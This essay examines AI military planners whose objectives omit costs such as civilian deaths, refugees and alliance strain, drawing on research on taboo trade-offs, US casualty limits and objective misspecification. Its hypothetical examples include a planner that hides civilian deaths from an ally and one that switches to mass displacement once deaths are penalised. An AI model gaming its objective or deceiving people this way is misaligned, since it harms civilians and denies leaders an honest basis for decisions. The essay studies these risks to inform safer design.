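# Unstated costs of war and side-effect penalties for AI strategic planners

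## What is an AI planner told to achieve, and what is it not told?

Military planning turns a political aim into orders that armed forces can carry out. Political leaders supply the aim, such as freeing hostages or keeping a strait open. A staff of officers works out several ways to achieve it, estimates how each would go, and recommends one to a commander. An AI planner is a computer system that does part or all of the staff's work. It proposes or chooses military plans by scoring them against an objective. Researchers in several countries are designing such systems, and the United States already uses simpler ones in war.

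The result that leaders have told the planner to bring about is the stated aim. Leaders rarely add what they would pay for it. A human staff fills much of that gap from common knowledge, since nobody has to explain to a colonel that the government would rather not lose an ally. A planner that scores plans only by the stated aim treats everything else as free. An unstated cost, then, is a harm that leaders care about, or would have to answer for, but never put into the objective. The main ones are these:

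- Civilian harm: deaths and injuries among people who take no part in the fighting, as when a strike hit a school in Minab during the 2026 Iran war.
- Alliance strain, which runs from a cooler tone between governments to the loss of bases.
- Refugee flows. People who flee need shelter and food somewhere, often in a country that had no say in the war.
- Economic damage, at home and abroad, from wrecked property to lost trade.
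- Postwar resentment: hatred that outlasts the fighting and may help to start the next round.

### Proposing, predicting, scoring

An AI planner proposes courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), predicts the results of each, and scores the predictions. The plan with the highest score goes to the commander or, in a more automated system, is converted directly into orders.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version that has all three. Several language-model agents turn the commander's intent, written as ordinary text, into a plan: one explores routes, one assesses the tactical situation, one coordinates the units, and one checks the result against hard constraints. The plan then runs in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will move and shifts its fire accordingly. After repeated runs, the system grades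 the plan on mission success, operational cost and trajectory deviation. Compared with asking one language model for a whole plan in a single step, the method raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7%. The simulator models movement, weapon range, the chance of a hit, suppression and damage. Going by that list, two plans that differed only in their effects on a nearby town would get the same scores.

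A South Korean design comes closer to a full staff process. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software that reads the order from higher command, generates courses of action, wargames each against the enemy's most likely move, and recommends one. The criteria for the recommendation include probability of success, estimated damage rates and the reliability of each plan. The software considers hospitals and heritage sites at an earlier stage, among the features of the area that may influence the operation. Park and colleagues exclude strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics as well as military matters. That limit is sensible for an engineering paper, but it also leaves alliances and refugees outside the design.

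The scoring step needs an objective function, the rule that turns a plan's expected results into one score. In the general form, the planner takes each possible outcome of a plan, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the products:

score(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × value(outcome)

If an outcome scores 1 when the stated aim is achieved and 0 when it is not, a plan's expected score is its chance of success. *Agentic Warfare*, by the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, suggests this rule when it describes agents that run millions of simulations and optimise courses of action "to maximize the probability of victory". A fuller rule might subtract something for lost aircraft, time or fuel, each with its own weight. Any harm left out of the rule has a weight of zero, even if nobody chose that weight.

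### An invented operation

Suppose a government wants to stop rocket fire from a border region and gives an AI planner only that aim. The planner comes up with three plans. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance that the rocket fire stops | Civilian deaths | People displaced | Chance that an ally withdraws its bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: heavy bombing | 0.90 | 3,000 | 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Plan B: slower, precise strikes | 0.80 | 600 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
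| Plan C: blockade and talks | 0.55 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| No operation | – | 500 | 60,000 | – |
| Before the rockets began | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The death and displacement figures are yearly totals from every cause, including the rockets. This is why Plan C's total of 200 deaths can be lower than the 500 deaths the rockets cause if the government does nothing. The table has no columns for economic damage or postwar resentment, though any of the plans could cause both.

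A planner that scores only the stated aim uses only the first column, so it picks Plan A, which is ten percentage points more likely to succeed than Plan B. Plan A also kills 2,400 more people, drives 300,000 more from their homes, and is five times as likely to lose the ally. The planner would still pick Plan A if it killed 30,000 people, because deaths don't affect its score.

A prime minister who saw the whole table might still choose Plan A, because rockets are falling on the country's own towns and Plan B's one-in-five chance of failure is a serious risk. But a planner that outputs only one recommendation and one score has already traded the harms in the table against the chance of success, at a rate nobody chose. AI safety researchers have proposed side-effect penalties, which subtract points for changes to the world that the planner's goal did not require, partly to catch harms that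 nobody thought to list.

### Costs that feed back and costs that do not

An AI planner would avoid some harms without being told to, if it could foresee that they would lower its chance of success. Brutality can backfire in this way when allies leave, informants stop talking, or bereaved people take up arms.

Losing the ally's bases would affect the stated aim, because it would make the operation less likely to succeed. Suppose that Plan A succeeds with probability 0.95 if the ally stays and 0.85 if it leaves, and that the ally is equally likely to do either. The average is the 0.90 in the table, so that figure already includes this harm. A variant of Plan A that was certain to keep the ally would score 0.95, and the planner would rank it first without being told to protect the alliance.

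But the planner is rewarded for keeping the ally, which it might do either by killing fewer civilians or by hiding the deaths from the ally until the operation is over. Both variants score 0.95, and the objective function has no term that distinguishes them.

Other costs never affect the score, either because they fall on other people or because they come too late. If 400,000 people cross into a neighbouring country and fill its schools and hospitals, that country bears the burden, which doesn't affect whether the rocket fire stops. If the government judges success after twelve months, a boy who loses his family in the bombing and joins an armed group six years later has no effect on the result. Judging success over a longer period would capture the effect of his joining, but still not the burden on the neighbouring country.

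Each of the five costs falls partly inside the planner's objective and partly outside it. Refugees count when they block roads the army needs, but not when they are in a camp abroad. Economic damage counts if it cuts the army's own fuel supply, but not if it raises the price of bread overseas. Even a civilian death counts only if it lowers the chance of success, for example through the anger it causes.

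Human doctrine partly does the same. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of US joint planning doctrine, has commanders identify each option's risks, probability of success and costs, "including casualties". It defines risk broadly, in terms of harm to something valued, but one way it offers to assess risk is by the cost to, or impact on, achieving the objective. A staff that followed only that last part would count the costs that affect the objective and miss the rest. Officers have other rules and their own consciences to help them account for those remaining costs, while an objective function includes only the terms written into it.

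Better prediction therefore helps a planner avoid only the harms that affect its goal. A far-sighted planner would lose fewer allies by accident, but it would have no more reason than a short-sighted one to spare people whose suffering never affects the rockets.

### What is in use or in development in 2026

Most of the public evidence on working systems comes from the United States. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, a six-page memo of 9 January. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. Together, the two projects cover all three steps of a planner.

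Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI safety, alignment means how well a system's goals match what the people directing it want, so an objective that omits civilian deaths is a clear example of imperfect alignment. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk. His judgement may be defensible for a tool that routes cargo aircraft, but it is much harder to defend for one that plans campaigns, where a mismatch could kill thousands of people. He also told the department to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if it were at war, and ordered monthly reports on how fast the projects deploy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI.

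In June the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, which it is developing with three regional commands. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds", but not to select or strike targets on their own. The department promises testing, oversight and a "reduction of collateral risk", but does not explain how the agents would measure that risk or rank the options. A defence official who spoke to Defense One for *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* was enthusiastic about agents in general but expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

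More is public about the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command platform built by the software company Palantir. The armed forces use it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user picks a target the software has detected, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it. In public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Information on where civilians are is available in the same interface but is not among those three criteria, so the user has to weigh it and may have little time to do so. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every minute and a half across the whole force.

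Other tools plan at a higher level. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave to Scale AI, is meant to draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. MeriTalk named the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as its first users. The head of US Transportation Command described a more limited use in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). He said his staff uses AI to generate transport options for the commander of the nuclear forces to consider. That commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said he would keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons.

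The Army's experimental COA-GPT also generates and compares courses of action. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the programme manager says that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle. The developers have partly addressed this so far with an interface that lets officers draw on a shared map. A drawing can show where the troops should go, but it is a poor way to convey how many displaced families would be too many.

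### The superhuman strategist

All of these decision aids offer options, and a person who knows things the software was never given picks one. The worry about unstated costs also concerns a possible future AI strategist that plans wars better than any human staff and whose advice a government would find hard to refuse.

An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a term researchers generally keep for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence. The office that runs Maven and Agent Network is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone.

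*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read documents on ten fictional crises and wrote a brief on each, and a language-model judge marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by expert planners. The best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, the briefs contained 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the writer had to infer. In one scenario, US forces protect Cuban civilians while their commander also has orders to prepare regime-change plans for possible later use. A good brief should identify the tension between these tasks and keep them separate. The benchmark classes this as a point to be inferred, although one of the documents says the tasks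 must be kept separate.

Six in ten failures were omissions, which leave no wrong sentence for a reviewer to catch. The scores need careful interpretation because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected no human briefs for comparison, and the expert planners agreed with one another only moderately. Still, a planner has to infer unstated costs, and these models did worst at inference.

A superhuman strategist would presumably not have that weakness. It could infer from a government's speeches and past conduct that the government would hate to see 3,000 civilians dead, and it could forecast the death toll better than any staff. But the forecast would affect its choice of plan only if the objective function had a term for civilian deaths. The human safeguard would also be weaker. A commander today can look at Plan A, think of the ally and the refugees, and reject it. If a plan were too intricate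 for any staff to check, he would have to ask the strategist what else the plan would do, and know which harms to ask about.

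## Why do political leaders not say what a life is worth in war?

A government could fill the gap in a planner's objective by stating how many deaths it would accept for a better chance of success. In the invented operation, Plan A is ten percentage points more likely to succeed than Plan B but would kill 2,400 more civilians, or 240 per point. A prime minister who told the planner that she would accept at most 50 deaths per point would rule Plan A out. But it is hard to imagine a prime minister saying such a thing in public.

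### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock traces this kind of reluctance to sacred values, which a community considers so important that it thinks even comparing them with ordinary goods is wrong. He distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money.

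In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to routine and taboo purchases. They first asked 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, what people should be free to buy and sell. Five of the purchases were routine, such as food or a lawyer's services. Nine were taboo, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

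The next experiment comes closer to a war cabinet's problem. Its 228 participants read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Average outrage came out like this:

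| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert when he agonised over which of two children to save, but worse of him when he agonised over whether to spend the hospital's money on saving one child. Even when he saved Johnny, which most of them thought was right, outrage was about 3.4 if he had thought for a long time first, compared with 1.51 if he had decided at once. Participants were angriest (5.71), and keenest to see him punished, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital.

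The experiment measured reactions to a fictional manager and doesn't show how real leaders behave. But a leader who expects such reactions has good reason to avoid the subject, because assigning a value to civilian deaths in advance means deliberating at length and leaving a written record.

An objective function makes the problem worse because it puts every harm on one scale. Suppose it subtracts points for each civilian death and for each billion dollars of lost trade. Anyone can then divide one weight by the other to calculate how many deaths the government would accept to save a billion dollars, although no minister meant to answer that question.

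Politicians can get around the taboo in public by describing the trade-off differently. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone has redescribed it as routine or tragic. A minister could leave out the money and defend Plan A as a painful choice between the lives of border villagers and those of people near the rocket launchers, but that is harder to do with a list of weights.

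### When a better offer makes things worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required a painful concession from the participants' own side. Settlers, for example, considered giving up 99% of the West Bank. A randomly chosen third of the participants judged the deal alone, and another third judged it with an added material benefit, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The rest judged a version in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred, such as the Palestinians' claim to a right of return.

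The results depended on whether people regarded the issue as sacred. Some participants opposed the concession but would consider it for a large enough benefit, and the added benefit softened their opposition. Others, including 46% of the settlers, said that no benefit could justify it. Among these people, adding a benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect. Among the students who held the issues sacred, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

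The deals were hypothetical, and saying you support violence is very different from committing it. Still, the participants lived with the conflict they were judging. *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts such surveys with the usual studies of American college students, and adds interviews with leaders on both sides.

An AI planner could wrongly assume that money makes up for resentment, and recommend heavy bombing followed by generous compensation. The offer could plausibly add to the anger, though this is a guess, because Ginges and colleagues studied land and recognition rather than compensation for deaths.

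### Blame, coalitions and secrecy

Leaders also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as avoiding blame. If a minister announces before a war that 1,000 civilian deaths would be acceptable, the opposition can use the figure against her whether or not the death toll exceeds it. They can say she failed by her own standard if 2,000 people die, or accuse her of planning for the deaths if 900 do.

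Vagueness also holds coalitions together. If one governing party would accept 200 deaths to stop the rocket fire and its partner would accept 5,000, both can still vote for an operation "to stop the rocket fire". Stating a number would split them before the operation began. The same is true of allied governments that have to agree on a joint campaign.

Another reason is that an enemy could use a published limit to work out how many civilians to keep beside each launcher. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, made a similar argument about the law to Defense Daily. He said that if every strike certain to kill civilians were illegal, fighters would have an incentive to surround themselves with civilians, as many already do. This is a good reason to keep a limit from the public, but leaders could still give an AI planner a classified one.

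Some leaders may not state a number because they don't have one. A prime minister who has never had to choose between an ally's bases and a better chance of ending the rocket attacks may only discover what she thinks when she has to choose. If so, she could only guess if asked earlier, and an AI planner would treat her guess as an instruction.

### The non-combatant casualty cut-off value

Armed forces have nonetheless written down how many civilian casualties they will accept. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, a drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar get into his car. A military lawyer in Florida refused permission to fire because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, and Omar escaped. Peter Gersten, a retired colonel who ran the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that US Central Command later held a conference to agree on numbers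 in advance. He said the main purpose was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and other "second guessers". The effort led to a limit of 30 civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

By 2011 such limits were called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. The value is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a local commander can approve a strike. Planners estimate how many civilians are within the blast radius, and if the estimate exceeds the limit, the request goes up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the president. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the military set the numbers in secret, with approval from the defence secretary and the president.

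The value determines who decides whether to attack, but the decision must still follow the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule requires comparing the two but sets no numerical standard for doing so.

The limits varied with politics and with the target. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) gives the limit as zero in Afghanistan, because civilian deaths there damaged relations with the government, and higher in Iraq and Syria. Officials told Military Times (2016) that strikes in some areas were allowed to cause up to ten civilian casualties, depending on the time, the place and the value of the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

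Even the written limits were lower than what commanders would accept. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to go as high as 15 civilian deaths. Gersten said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Perhaps Gersten asked only when he had a strong case. Either way, a planner that treated the written limit as the most deaths the command would accept would have been wrong.

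A limit on each strike also does not cap the total number of deaths. A campaign of 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill two civilians, would comply with a limit of ten per strike and still kill an expected 2,000 civilians.

The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful, a spokesman told Defense Daily. Deptula thought the limit of zero had prolonged the war against Islamic State and given the group more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, said the military never checked its predictions of civilian deaths against the actual deaths. His team had estimated civilian numbers from old census figures.

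### Payments to the bereaved

The US military has also put prices on deaths after a strike. *Military Operations*, a 2007 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the condolence payments that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could make to civilians their forces had harmed, generally $2,500 for a death. In September 2004 the command in Iraq capped payments at $2,500 for a death, $1,000 for a serious injury and $500 for damaged property. Two months later it raised the caps for injury and property damage to $2,500. In the report's example, a family that lost two members when US forces hit their car could receive up to $7,500, made up of $2,500 for each death and $2,500 for the car.

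Individual payments are even stranger. The Intercept (2015) found one payment of $156,720 for 22 people killed and 23 wounded in Afghanistan, or about $3,500 per person. Another payment, of $160,000, replaced a dozen commercial vehicles at about $13,300 each. Just Security's *Condolence Payments FY 2015* (2018) lists $1,000 for the death of a son and $5,000 for an injury. A separate scheme for harm outside combat, such as traffic accidents, could pay up to $100,000.

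The military says its condolence payments aren't meant to put a value on a life, according to ProPublica's *Money as an Apology*. The Department of Defense's 2020 *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* call the payments "nominal" and forbid commanders to use them as compensation for the value of a loss. Their main purpose is to keep the local population friendly, and only civilians who are themselves friendly to the United States can receive them. The amounts therefore reflect how much goodwill is worth to the mission. Where US forces need less of it, they may pay nothing. In 2019, the military made 65 payments in Afghanistan, six in Iraq and none anywhere else, according to The Intercept (2020).

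A planner that priced a life at $2,500 would value Plan A's 2,400 additional deaths at $6 million. The United States spent more than that on condolence payments in Iraq in fiscal year 2006.

### What a soldier's life is worth

Governments also price their own soldiers' lives, usually without saying so, when they decide how much protection to buy. Economists measure such choices with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $750 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7.5 million to prevent one expected death. The method has roots in early defence planning at the research organisation RAND, which wanted to avoid valuing pilots' lives, but the Air Force insisted that it address the question.

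*Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* applies this reasoning to the Second World War. It compares US units that relied on tanks with units that relied on troops, and estimates what it would have cost to prevent one more American death without fighting less effectively. If the government bought protection until it was no longer worth the money, that cost is the value it placed on a life. The estimated cost, in 2009 dollars, was at most $0.5 million for an infantryman and $2 million to $6 million for a soldier in an armoured unit. The paper estimates that people at the time valued their own lives at $1 million to $2 million. Moving some money from armoured units to the infantry would have saved more soldiers.

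The cost per life saved varied similarly in a later case. Rohlfs and Sullivan studied the US Army's replacement of light vehicles with better-protected ones. They estimated that the first round of replacements in infantry units cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below their threshold of $7.5 million. In administrative and support units, the new vehicles didn't reduce deaths.

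Calling these figures "values" assumes that the buyers knew how many lives their purchases would save. A general who sent too few tanks to the infantry may have cared about infantrymen as much as anyone else but misjudged how many of them tanks would save.

### Soldiers against foreign civilians

Most of these sums weigh lives against money, but many people answer readily when researchers ask them to trade lives for lives. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran that had stalled. The president could press on to Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they report that about 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% still did when it would kill two million.

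When the number of civilians killed for each soldier saved rose from five to a hundred, support fell by only eight points. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, extended this research to Britain, France and Israel and found that Americans were not alone in being willing to accept such strikes.

The findings fit Tetlock's account, because weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives is a tragic trade-off and people are willing to discuss it. They also suggest that a silent leader is not always hiding a value the public would find too low. Leaders fear that casualties on their own side will lose them votes, and many voters would apparently accept a great many foreign deaths to avoid those casualties. But these answers are a poor guide for a planner, because they come from people who will never have to give the order and they barely change when the death toll is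 twenty times higher.

### Could a planner learn the price from past conduct?

If leaders' choices imply a limit on how many deaths they will accept for a given gain, a planner could try to infer that limit from the choices. Suppose the prime minister picks Plan B over Plan C, accepting 400 more deaths for 25 more points of success, or 16 deaths per point. By rejecting Plan A, she has refused to accept 240 deaths per point. If deaths were the only harm she considered, her limit would lie between 16 and 240, and further choices would narrow the range. The planner could then use the result to set its penalty weight, the number that determines how heavily harm counts against the stated aim.

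But she may have rejected Plan A because of the ally's bases, in which case her choice reveals little about how she values deaths. Real records have the same problem and several others.

Governments and armed forces have valued lives inconsistently. One government valued a soldier in an armoured unit several times as highly as an infantryman, and one military allowed ten civilian casualties in parts of one country and none in another. A planner could average these values, but the result would be a figure that nobody ever chose.

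The rules also keep changing. In 2013 President Obama required "near-certainty" that strikes on terrorists would harm no civilians, but the White House later said the standard did not apply to the bombing of Iraq and Syria, PBS reported. The Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, according to officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). A planner trained on older decisions would value civilian lives as an earlier government did, even when planning for a different one.

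A death toll doesn't show what the commander expected. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. A planner that looked only at the result would conclude that the general who approved the strike thought killing two snipers was worth 100 civilian deaths. According to Defense Daily, the investigating officer found that the general hadn't known the civilians were there and would not have approved the strike if he had.

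Past conduct may also show only what leaders got away with. Garlasco said that US ground investigations in Afghanistan stopped in 2015. The Pentagon acknowledged 21 civilian deaths in Syria over the period The Intercept examined in 2020, and none of them seem to appear in its report on condolence payments. A planner would learn from such records to give little weight to deaths where nobody counts them.

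The best reply is that a plan implies a value for a life even when leaders refuse to state one. Whoever chooses Plan A has accepted 240 deaths per point, even if nobody calculates the figure, and critics can't challenge a figure they never see. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-off values on similar grounds, telling Defense Daily that without them nothing forces a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values meant less harm to civilians.

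People can also treat a stated number as permission. By Gersten's account, the early limits were partly meant to let commanders tell their lawyers to stand down, and a planner with a limit of 30 might give no weight to the first 30 deaths. Even so, the case for stating a value for a life is stronger for an AI planner than for a general, because Gersten could wake Austin when a number looked wrong, whereas a planner may apply the same number to thousands of options before anyone looks at it.

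Staff would do better to ask the prime minister about her past choices than to treat those choices as her answer. They could tell her that her record implies a rate somewhere between 16 and 240 deaths per point, and ask whether she stands by it. Tetlock's experiments suggest that she would hate to be asked. If she declines to answer, the planner still has to rank the plans, and a planner built on a language model may use whatever rates its own choices imply.

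## What do AI planners do with costs that nobody wrote down?

An AI planner that gives a harm no weight has no reason to cause it for its own sake, but sparing people usually takes time or resources that it could use for its stated aim. A pilot who waits for a street to empty loses time. An army that carries food to displaced families has fewer trucks for ammunition, so a planner that gives those families no weight will use the trucks for ammunition.

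Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but a shared limit, such as a fixed budget, means that more of one eventually requires less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the features, and the machine raises its score as far as the limit allows. If it settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

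Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, so the best split gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. An objective that includes only revenue and engagement is highest when those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. When the researchers plotted overall value as the system optimized this objective, it rose at first and fell only later. A government that tried out a planner in a few small operations could likewise see good results from an objective that would do great harm in a long war.

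They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile and a missing feature can fall far enough.

A shared limit describes much of war fairly well. Precision takes time, surveillance and expensive weapons, which is why Plan B is less likely to succeed than Plan A. It fits less well where a harm also hurts the mission, as when an angry ally closes its bases. The theorem also concerns a machine that has maximized its score. A planner that compares millions of plans gets closer to that maximum than a staff that compares three, which stops far short of it.

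### Plan A2

Suppose the government in the invented operation now has the planner subtract 0.1 from a plan's score for every 1,000 civilian deaths. This penalty treats 100 deaths as equal to one percentage point of success, which is within the range of 16 to 240 deaths that the prime minister's choices implied. Plan B then scores higher than Plan A, 0.74 to 0.60.

But the planner searches again with its new objective and finds Plan A2, which drives the population out before the bombing starts, perhaps by cutting off water and power. Plan A2 is as likely to succeed as Plan A and causes only 500 deaths, but it displaces 900,000 people.

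| | Chance of success | Civilian deaths | People displaced | Score with deaths priced | Score with deaths and displacement priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 3,000 | 400,000 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Plan B | 0.80 | 600 | 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Plan C | 0.55 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Plan A2 | 0.90 | 500 | 900,000 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Plan A2 scores highest, at 0.85. Under the original objective it would only have tied with Plan A. The penalty on deaths led the planner to choose it, because emptying the region lowered the death toll with the least loss to the plan's score. The penalty did save lives, and some governments might accept the result. But nobody decided that a better chance of success and 100 fewer deaths than under Plan B justified driving another 800,000 people from their homes.

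The staff could add a second penalty, say 0.02 for every 100,000 people displaced, and Plan B would score highest again. The planner might then find a plan that leaves people in their homes but wrecks their port. Each fix depends on somebody noticing the new harm, ideally before the operation starts.

Even a complete list of harms might not be enough, because an objective can cover everything and still value something wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate this with a machine that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible states. The machine values three of these states exactly as its designers do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A powerful optimiser with these values would crash the trains. They prove that such an objective can exist whenever the designers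 regard no state as perfect and their checks allow even one error. The proof does not show that training is likely to produce one.

### How much would the planner need to know?

Fixing harms one at a time works only if there is a limited number of them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) worked out a minimum for how much a designer must convey to a very capable machine to make it safe. In their model, the designer can give the machine only an objective that approximates the designer's true preferences. The objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the machine brings them about. The machine learns how the world works, then picks the course of action with the highest expected score.

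Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a safety threshold, which they place between the outcomes of two extreme cases. In the first, a machine that has learned nothing, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable machine with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal and does far more damage.

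To stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The number p is the best chance a capable machine has of bringing about a particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. This chance is tiny when outcomes are very detailed, because most exact futures are out of reach. So the designer needs to describe roughly 1/p safe futures, not just one.

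Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the rest are unsafe, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe one. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. That much data fits in a small computer file, but a prime minister answering yes-or-no questions would have to answer about 4 million of them or more, since each answer supplies at most one bit. A planner could get many of the bits from laws, speeches and past orders instead. The requirement becomes hopeless only with much larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest such numbers for a coding agent, with terabytes needed to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes on the list. Nobody knows the right numbers for a war.

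The same theory has a more hopeful part, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the machine by subtracting points for behaviour that strays from a harmless default. However little information the objective carries, some combination of objective and limit will do better than the default. The machine achieves nothing if the limit is too tight and causes a catastrophe if it is too loose. Developers apply such limits by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the better plans in a trusted set, limit a planner in a similar way. The theorem doesn't give the right limit, and a general who fears that the enemy's planner has no limit will want to loosen the limit on his own.

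### Do the assumptions hold in war?

Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer fixes the objective before the machine learns about the world. A war cabinet can revise the objective later, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regular corrections can keep a machine useful if it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. At the pace of the Iran war's first day, a cabinet that met each morning would have corrected the objective only after the first thousand strikes, and it couldn't have undone the deaths.

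The main theorem treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, so you can't infer how bad one outcome is from how bad another is. In war this is plainly false, since a prime minister who dreads 3,000 deaths also dreads 3,001. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that are equally good or bad, and argue that grouping would not help much. But their argument only covers the special case where the outcomes in a group are either all within reach or all out of reach. A capable planner could nearly always reach some outcome in the group "fewer than 1,000 civilian deaths", if only by doing very little. That would make p close to 1 and the requirement only a few bits. However, Plan A2 and Plan B both fall in that group and are far from equally good, so an objective that is easy to state because its groups are broad leaves out differences that leaders care about.

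The theory also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is possible. In war the two are related, because leaders choose their aims partly by asking generals what the armed forces can do. The theory needs a default that is both harmless and acceptable, but in the invented operation, doing nothing leaves 500 people dead each year.

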